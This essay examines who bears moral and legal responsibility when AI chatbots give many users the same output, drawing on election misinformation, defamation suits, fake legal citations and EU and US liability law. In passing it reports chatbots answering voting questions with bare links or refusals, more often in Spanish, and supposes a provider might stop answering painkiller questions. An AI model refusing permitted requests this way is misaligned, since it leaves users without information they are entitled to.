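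Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains a version of the argument. Anthropic writes that all copies of a model generation have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be the best policy. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

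Imagining all the people who might send a given message works well for deciding whether to answer a dangerous question, because it includes the few who would misuse the answer. It works less well for variety, which requires imagining all the answers together too. If Claude considers a thousand requests for a wedding speech one at a time, it may put the same joke in every speech because that joke is the best choice for each, even though a thousand different speeches would probably be better overall.

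OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, consists largely of defaults that apply unless a developer or user changes them. Each such default is a policy in the relevant sense. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI also commits not to let its models be used to erode participation in civic processes. That wording seems aimed at deliberate misuse, so it's unclear whether it covers an honest mistake about a deadline.

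Documents like these matter for responsibility mainly as evidence of what a company foresaw. If a company has written that its model's mistakes compound, it can hardly claim later that it didn't know.

#### Developers can't foresee each output

A model's next answer is often unpredictable, but to be responsible for its errors, a developer needs to foresee only the kind of error and roughly how common it is. Warnings about voting information were public for more than two years before the midterms. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports on a test from early 2024 in which a majority of testers rated about half of the models' answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service for voting by text message in California, as PBS also reported.

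De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) gave more recent warnings in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In June 2026, they asked six models questions about ten states and found that 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers published the results in September, which left the companies some time to respond.

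States United found error rates of 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI in the fall of 2025, and no errors for either in February 2026. A developer could cite the improvement as reassuring, but it is a weak reason to stop checking before November. The second round covered only three states, and at least 79 of its 402 responses were bare lists of links, which make no claims that could be wrong.

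#### Users choose what to adopt

Users freely choose whether to give a speech a chatbot writes or believe a date it supplies, and that choice takes some responsibility away from the developer, especially for the speeches. A best man can read the whole speech before he gives it. The only thing he doesn't know is that thousands of others have the same one, which the developer could find out from its logs.

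The voting case is different because a voter can't tell from the answer alone that a deadline is wrong. A careful voter can check the state's election website, but that is easier if the chatbot mentions it. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its answers to other voting questions. The higher figure shows that ChatGPT can refer voters to these sites, and that its failure to do so elsewhere isn't the user's doing.

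Some users haven't chosen to consult an AI. Google places its AI summaries above ordinary search results, and 60% of American adults say they read them.

#### No single developer can undo convergence

This objection does not apply to the voting errors, because each company can correct its own product whatever its competitors do. The large differences between chatbots suggest that many of the errors were avoidable.

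It has some force in the case of the loss of variety. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of users, and each company's model puts the cooking joke in half of its speeches. Two randomly chosen speeches will both contain the joke 25% of the time. If one company's model stops using the joke and the others don't, the joke's overall share falls from 50% to 40%, and the chance that two speeches both contain it falls to 16%. One company with a fifth of the market can't restore the old variety, but it can remove more than a third of these matches.

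A developer is therefore responsible only for its own contribution to the combined effect. It is harder to say how much it should sacrifice for variety. If it makes its outputs more varied, users who want a dependable speech might prefer a rival's product, although the experiments on training for variety suggest that quality need not suffer.

### Responsibility for fixing things

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that blame, which concerns what people have already done, was poorly suited to problems that arise when many people follow accepted rules. In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she proposed a *social connection model*, in which people whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results share a responsibility to change it, even if none of them is guilty of anything. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers contribute to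 the system by buying the clothes, even though they don't set the wages or lock the factory doors.

How much each party should do depends partly on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and how easily they can act with others. By these standards, AI companies should do the most about uniform writing, because they have the most power over the process and profit the most from it. Users have an interest in change but little power alone.

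In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too lightly. She argued that someone who has a responsibility to fix a problem but does nothing for years eventually deserves blame for not acting. This seems right, and it connects the two kinds of responsibility. A company that first learned of its voting errors in 2024 might have had only a duty to repair them. If it had taken no serious steps by October 2026, it would also be to blame for the errors that followed.

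Much of the writing about chatbots and elections recommends what to do next. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a growing need for coordination between election administrators, AI companies and civil society, and for more money and expertise in election offices. De la Fuente and colleagues want officials to keep their information up to date and easy for AI systems to retrieve, and developers to close the gap between English and Spanish. An article on Tech Policy Press suggests requiring companies to have internal policies on elections, which independent auditors could check.

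OpenAI has already made some repairs. By October 20, 2026, ChatGPT was using voting data from Democracy Works throughout the US, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Democracy Works gathers the data with state and local officials and watches for changes. Voter registration in Texas had closed about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, though ChatGPT may have started using the data earlier.

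A fix can also create a new problem. In February 2026, Google's AI began answering many election queries with links alone. This removed the risk of a false statement, but it also removed the advice on which link to trust, and the share of responses mentioning state election sites fell from 55.6% to zero. Declining to answer also affects users unevenly. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

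#### Whom the public would hold responsible

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about who should deal with such failures. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, all based on real incidents. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks the chatbot for recipes. Many participants called on government and industry to address the risks, and many also called on users and the public.

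The people surveyed were well aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices about design, data and release. This matters for interpreting the survey, because people who don't know about a developer's choices may expect too much of users and too little of the developer.

The paper also cites two earlier studies of whom people hold responsible for AI. In one, people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm. In the other, Americans assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. People could consistently hold both views, because the first is about blame for past harm and the second is about who should prevent future harm. Neither result settles who is morally responsible, since the public can be mistaken.

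### Developer, business, user and publisher

The table shows how the conditions apply to four parties. A *deploying business* builds somebody else's model into its own product, and a *publisher* presents the output to an audience.

| Party | Wrong voting information | A million similar speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Large contribution and control; errors foreseeable as a rate | Large contribution; controls only its own share; sameness foreseeable |
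| Deploying business | Controls instructions, data sources and whether to answer | Controls how speeches vary within its own product |
| User | Little control over the answer; can check it | Full control over one speech; can't see the others |
| Publisher | Can check before publishing; knows people will rely on it | Contributes if readers copy the text |

For the voting errors, the developers meet every condition. Whether they also deserve blame depends on what precautions were reasonable, and the best evidence of that is how the products differ. In the June test, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Claude also did worse than ChatGPT in the October test. However, the June test used the developer interface for both models, and the October test used it for part of its work on Claude, so Anthropic's point about missing safeguards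 could apply to both tests. If the nonprofit's comparison with the website is sound, Anthropic is more to blame than OpenAI.

The business that deploys a model can matter as much as the developer. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, yet Copilot was wrong on voting questions about two and a half times as often as ChatGPT. If the underlying models were similar in October, most of that difference came from Microsoft's choices of instructions and sources. A business also has more reason to take care when it invites people to rely on its chatbot for particular information. A county that puts a chatbot on its elections page should check its answers about deadlines far more thoroughly than a shoe shop whose chatbot happens to get the same question.

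A business that supplies wedding speeches can be in a better position than the developer to keep them varied. A wedding-planning site knows what all its customers want and can see every speech it has supplied. It could give each customer a different opening, or ask the couple's friends for stories first. If the site advertises personal speeches but sells everyone the same one, it is also misleading its customers, which is a clearer wrong than making speeches less varied.

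Most voters who rely on a wrong date are at worst a little careless about their own interests. They are more responsible if they pass the date on, because their friends may trust it more coming from them than from a chatbot. Dana, for example, deserves some blame for forwarding the wrong date without checking it. The best man can do his part by adding a story only he could tell.

A newspaper that prints a chatbot's wrong deadline in its voter guide is responsible for the error on ordinary grounds. It had time to call the election office, and it knew that readers would act on what it printed. The newspaper's fault doesn't reduce the developer's, because both can be fully to blame for the same missed vote.

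## How the law divides liability for a repeated output

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same missed vote, but a court that awards someone $100,000 has to decide who pays. Courts mostly decide this one victim at a time, so it isn't obvious why a million other people getting the same chatbot reply should matter.

One reason is that repeated errors can be evidence against the company. If one person takes a dangerous amount of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice, the company can argue that the person worded the question badly or misread the answer. That argument is much weaker if 400 people each worded the question differently and all got the same wrong dose. In product cases, American courts let plaintiffs use other accidents that happened in similar enough circumstances to show that a product had a defect or that its maker knew about one.

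Repetition can also make small claims worth bringing. A $40 loss is usually too small to sue over, but if the same answer costs a million people $40 each, the total is $40 million, and one case might cover them all. Other losses are so widely spread, or so hard to put a price on, that nobody has a claim. For example, if many best men use the same AI-written joke, wedding guests lose some variety but can't sue over it.

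### No-fault liability in the European Union

Under EU law, the manufacturer of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took all reasonable care. The revised rule applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. Under its recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot can also count as a product if the company supplies it commercially.

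A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, whatever a particular user believed. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the AI can make mistakes is not a complete defense. But a better product on the market doesn't in itself prove a defect, so a claimant needs more than evidence that a rival's chatbot gets the dose right.

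A shared error makes later claims easier to prove in two ways. First, a court can treat a product as defective without testing it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a model are more alike than pacemakers from one factory, but users may get different samples or instructions, so a court might still want proof that the claimant's version gave the wrong dose. Second, once a claimant has proved a defect, the court should presume that it caused the injury if similar cases show that it typically does.

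The biggest obstacle is that the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. Similarly, the EU's highest court held in 2021, under the old rules, that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose should be treated like the horseradish column. The best reply is that the column was a finished text, while the software produces a chatbot's answer as it runs, and under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. I find this reply more convincing for a chatbot than for an e-book, but courts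 have not yet decided the point under the new rules.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. The table shows how it applies to harms that a shared output could cause, assuming the output counts as a defect.

| Harm | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| An overdose, or a medically recognized psychological injury | Yes |
| Malicious code from an invented package erases family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
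| The same code erases a company's records | No, because the data are professional |
| Money lost on a bad investment tip | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Every employer rejects the same applicant | No, even if the reason is discrimination |
| A missed vote, or a million similar speeches | No |

The directive also doesn't cover money lost through an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan makes the customer bear such losses.

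If a business builds a defective model into its own product, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the business or the model's developer (*joint and several liability*). The two companies must then divide the cost between themselves. The manufacturer owes the same amount even if someone else contributed to the harm, but it may owe less if the injured person was careless. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use.

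Chatbots that were on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules until their makers substantially modify them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it creates or increases a hazard and changes what the product does in a way that wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment. Not every new model will meet that test, so companies and claimants will probably argue about which rules apply.

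EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, although consultation on a draft had ended on November 12. An EU directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another until national law implements it. An Austrian who takes a wrong dose in January may therefore have to rely on the old rules, or try to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

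People whose losses fall outside the directive depend on other national laws, which usually require them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, then withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties in the European Parliament are divided over it.

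### Negligence and product claims in the United States

In the United States, an injured person can usually claim for *negligence*, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Learned Hand, the judge who imagined a second author of Keats's ode, suggested a test for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if its cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$. If one correction protects $n$ people from the same error, the test becomes

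$$B < nPL$$

Suppose a wrong dose has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $200,000 injury, so the expected loss is $2 per user. Spending $50,000 to correct the error for one user would be unreasonable. If a million users get the same wrong dose, the expected loss is $2 million, and failing to spend the $50,000 is careless. If the million errors were all different, each might need its own correction. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but it shows why a company has less excuse for one error repeated to many users than for many different errors.

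Manufacturers of physical products can also be liable without negligence. No American state has enacted such a rule specifically for AI (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026), so claimants must persuade courts that a chatbot is a product under existing rules. Precedent is mixed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

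A chatbot that gives a dose has something in common with both. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's death, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the distinction.

### How far Section 230 reaches

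Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. This protection doesn't cover information that the company helped create.

Chatbots compose their own sentences, which suggests that the law doesn't protect them. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that it doesn't protect AI-generated content. The defense is much more plausible when a model accurately summarizes a false web page, because someone else provided the claim, than when the model made the claim up.

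Courts still apply Section 230 broadly to messages between people. One court barred claims that Apple, Snap, and Verizon should have blocked a man's communications with a victim (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*). But a Minnesota judge rejected TikTok's argument that the law shields its recommendation algorithm (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2026). Neither case was about text that a model wrote, so it remains unsettled whether Section 230 covers such text.

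### False statements about people

*Defamation* is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that American plaintiffs have filed at least six defamation suits over AI-generated statements within about two years. The table shows the best-known cases.

| Case | Who received the statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | One journalist, who didn't believe it | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
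| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Customers who searched for the company | Returned to Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Users of Meta's chatbot | Starbuck dropped the case |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Allegedly 2,843,917 users | A judge allowed it to proceed in July 2026 |

A plaintiff has to show *publication*, meaning that the statement reached at least one other person. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's AI generated false statements about him, including accusations of sexual assault. Google objected that he hadn't identified who received the statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) held that the alleged 2.8 million users, along with two people who had approached Starbuck about what they read, were enough at this early stage.

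The 2.8 million figure came from Google's own chatbot, which Starbuck accuses of constantly making things up. Adams accepted it only because Delaware courts, at this stage, ask whether an allegation is possible. Even if the figure is right, it counts people who received at least one falsehood about him. The suit lists 22 statements, ranging from a shooting to invented military service, so the total doesn't show how many people read any particular one.

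The accusation that Starbuck was at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol did recur, in four of the 22 statements. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Meta's chatbot had made the same false claim. A reader who checked one company's chatbot against the other's could have mistaken the repeated error for confirmation.

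The number of recipients matters more for damages than for publication, but who they are can matter even more. Wolf River, a solar company, says that Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who read this and cancelled a $150,000 contract. That cancellation is better evidence of loss than a million readers who immediately forgot the claim would be. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In Walters's case, the only recipient had checked the claim and rejected it, and Walters couldn't show any loss.

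When a chatbot gives a million users the same reply, it is unclear whether that counts as one publication or a million. Most states count a whole newspaper edition as a single publication, so that one article doesn't lead to endless lawsuits and new deadlines for suing. That rule fits a stored answer that everyone sees, but it fits a chatbot less well because the software generates a new reply for each user, like a person repeating a rumor in separate conversations.

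Repetition after a complaint can also prove fault. A public figure like Starbuck must show that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In Walters's case, the Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had a way of knowing the output was probably false. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's lawyers on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements date from August 14 or later. If the letters identified the same false claims and Google could have stopped them, their continued appearance would be evidence that Google knew they were false. But Adams hadn't seen the letters, and Starbuck still has to prove what they contained.

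Google also pointed to its warnings that the AI makes mistakes. Such warnings helped OpenAI win against Walters, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams left the question for later. Google did not cite Section 230 in its arguments for dismissal.

A court in Munich went further in a case about AI search summaries. On May 28, 2026, it held Google directly responsible for false claims about two publishing companies and ordered it not to repeat them, PPC Land reports. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International. Such an order suits a repeated falsehood because it can keep the claim from reaching future users, while damages only pay for harm already done.

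### Lawyers who file invented cases

Users can be liable for what they do with an output, and lawyers are the clearest examples. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT itself whether the cases were real, which is a weak check. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, jointly and severally. He accepted that lawyers may use AI, but they must make sure their filings are accurate.

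Showing that a hundred colleagues had received the same invented case from an AI wouldn't help a lawyer who cited it. Each of them signed a brief and could have looked the case up. Widespread reports of the problem weaken the excuse further, because every lawyer now has reason to check.

Other readers have some responsibility too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. But it refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

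These sanctions don't apply to the company whose model generated the fake case. A judge supervises the lawyers who appear in court, but someone would have to file a separate lawsuit to hold the model's developer liable.

### Joining claims, and losses without a claimant

In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If they seek damages, the shared questions must outweigh the individual ones. Whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose could be a shared question, but whether each user believed it, took the dose and became ill as a result would be individual. A class is therefore easier to form when the same answer causes everyone the same loss almost automatically, such as a fee they all paid.

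The same error can affect a whole class of people without giving each of them a claim, as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows. A credit bureau's software had compared names with a government list and wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for this error because the bureau had sent their reports to outside businesses. The Court found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm that a federal court could compensate, because nobody outside the bureau had seen the false alerts in their files.

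Contracts can also break up a class by sending disputes to private arbitration. Nguyen and colleagues cite a defamation suit over Microsoft's Bing chatbot that a federal court paused in 2024 so the dispute could go to arbitration. In the EU, consumer organizations and other approved bodies can bring representative actions, and the new product rules don't change that.

Nobody has an obvious legal claim for the loss of variety in writing or ideas, because it injures no particular person. A writer whose style has become more common can't point to lost property or a broken promise. Someone whom every employer rejects has a more serious loss, but American law mostly helps only if the reason was a protected characteristic such as race or sex, rather than a quirk of the software. In discrimination cases, a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides liability between the developer and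 the deployer according to their relative fault.

Public authorities can sometimes act when no individual can. Minnesota's suit against TikTok relies partly on consumer protection law, which lets the state sue on behalf of the public. A similar suit against a chatbot company would be easiest if the company had misled people, for example by advertising "unique" speeches and selling everyone the same one. It would be much harder if the speeches were merely alike.

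### Shared pricing software

Software that gave competitors similar advice has already led to a lawsuit. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords used the software to avoid competing. Landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and the software used competitors' data to suggest what each landlord should charge.

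American competition law doesn't forbid businesses from charging the same price, because they may just be reacting to the same market. Plaintiffs have to show an agreement. In a class action by tenants, a federal judge in Tennessee found enough to let the case proceed, chiefly because each landlord had shared its private data knowing that its competitors had to do the same. By October 2025, Greystar and 25 other companies had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle with the tenants.

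Using the same tool isn't enough by itself to make users liable. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The software didn't pool the hotels' confidential information, and each hotel had independently chosen to license it.

Most uses of a chatbot are closer to the hotels' case than to the landlords'. If a thousand bakeries ask a chatbot what to charge for a croissant and it tells them all $4, customers may pay more as a result. But the bakeries haven't agreed on anything or exchanged secrets, and most don't know that the others asked. A California law in force since January 2026 wouldn't obviously change this, since it concerns agreements or pressure to use pricing tools that rely on competitors' data. The case would be different if a chatbot company collected the bakeries' private sales figures and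 promised to keep prices up.

The remedy in RealPage's case is a more useful precedent than the rule about agreements. In a proposed settlement of November 2025, RealPage accepted limits on its software without admitting wrongdoing. It would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. One change to a shared tool, whether rent software or a chatbot, can affect everyone who uses it. But courts first need a legal wrong to remedy, and tenants who overpaid have a much clearer loss than people who get repetitive answers from a chatbot.

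### Splitting a loss between provider and user

When a provider and a user both contributed to an injury, an American jury may have to assign each a percentage of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when people also want to blame the AI, which can't be a defendant. They gave 199 Americans two of four invented cases each. The four included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deletes business data. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI can't legally bear fault and divided it among the other three.

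About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed it (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, rather than the company, when the AI was excluded. One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

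The 73% is a high estimate because it counts any shortfall as a leak, even when a juror just scales up everyone's share in proportion. Allowing for such scaling reduces the figure to 27%. Some of that 27% may be random, since people don't always give the same percentages twice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task with the AI still included. In two of the four cases, the researchers also wrote the scenario so that the company did not cause the harm, which gave jurors good reason not to assign it the AI's share.

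In the last phase, the jurors learned how their percentages would turn into money. Some saw rules with a sharp threshold, such as *contributory negligence*, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. This tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to help the victim, and few did. Under the threshold rules, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect, although together they increased victim-friendly outcomes by an estimated 3.9 percentage points.

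Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an injury that can't be divided. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The experiment is some evidence that jurors wouldn't find a rich company at fault just to make it pay, though real juries deliberate together and may behave differently.

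Under *proportionate liability*, by contrast, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose Tom publishes a chatbot's wrong dose without checking it, and a reader who follows the advice suffers a $100,000 injury. The jury wants to assign 10% of the fault to the reader, 25% to the provider, 50% to Tom and 15% to the AI, but it has to give the AI's share to somebody else. Tom can pay only $5,000. The table shows what the reader collects.

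| Who gets the AI's 15% | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Tom | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Reader | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the first row, the provider pays $40,000 under proportionate liability and $85,000 under joint and several liability. It can try to recover the extra $45,000 from Tom, but he doesn't have it. Joint and several liability protects the reader if the AI's share goes to Tom, but not if that share goes to the reader, as happened in 23 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI.

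The obvious objection is that a provider with 1% of the fault might have to pay almost everything. Repetition makes this more serious, because if a thousand people like Tom each publish the same wrong dose and each injure one reader, the provider faces a thousand claims while each of them faces one. In the first row, the provider's bill rises from $40 million to $85 million. A provider that expects such a bill has a strong reason to correct the dose, but it could also stop its chatbot from answering questions about painkillers.
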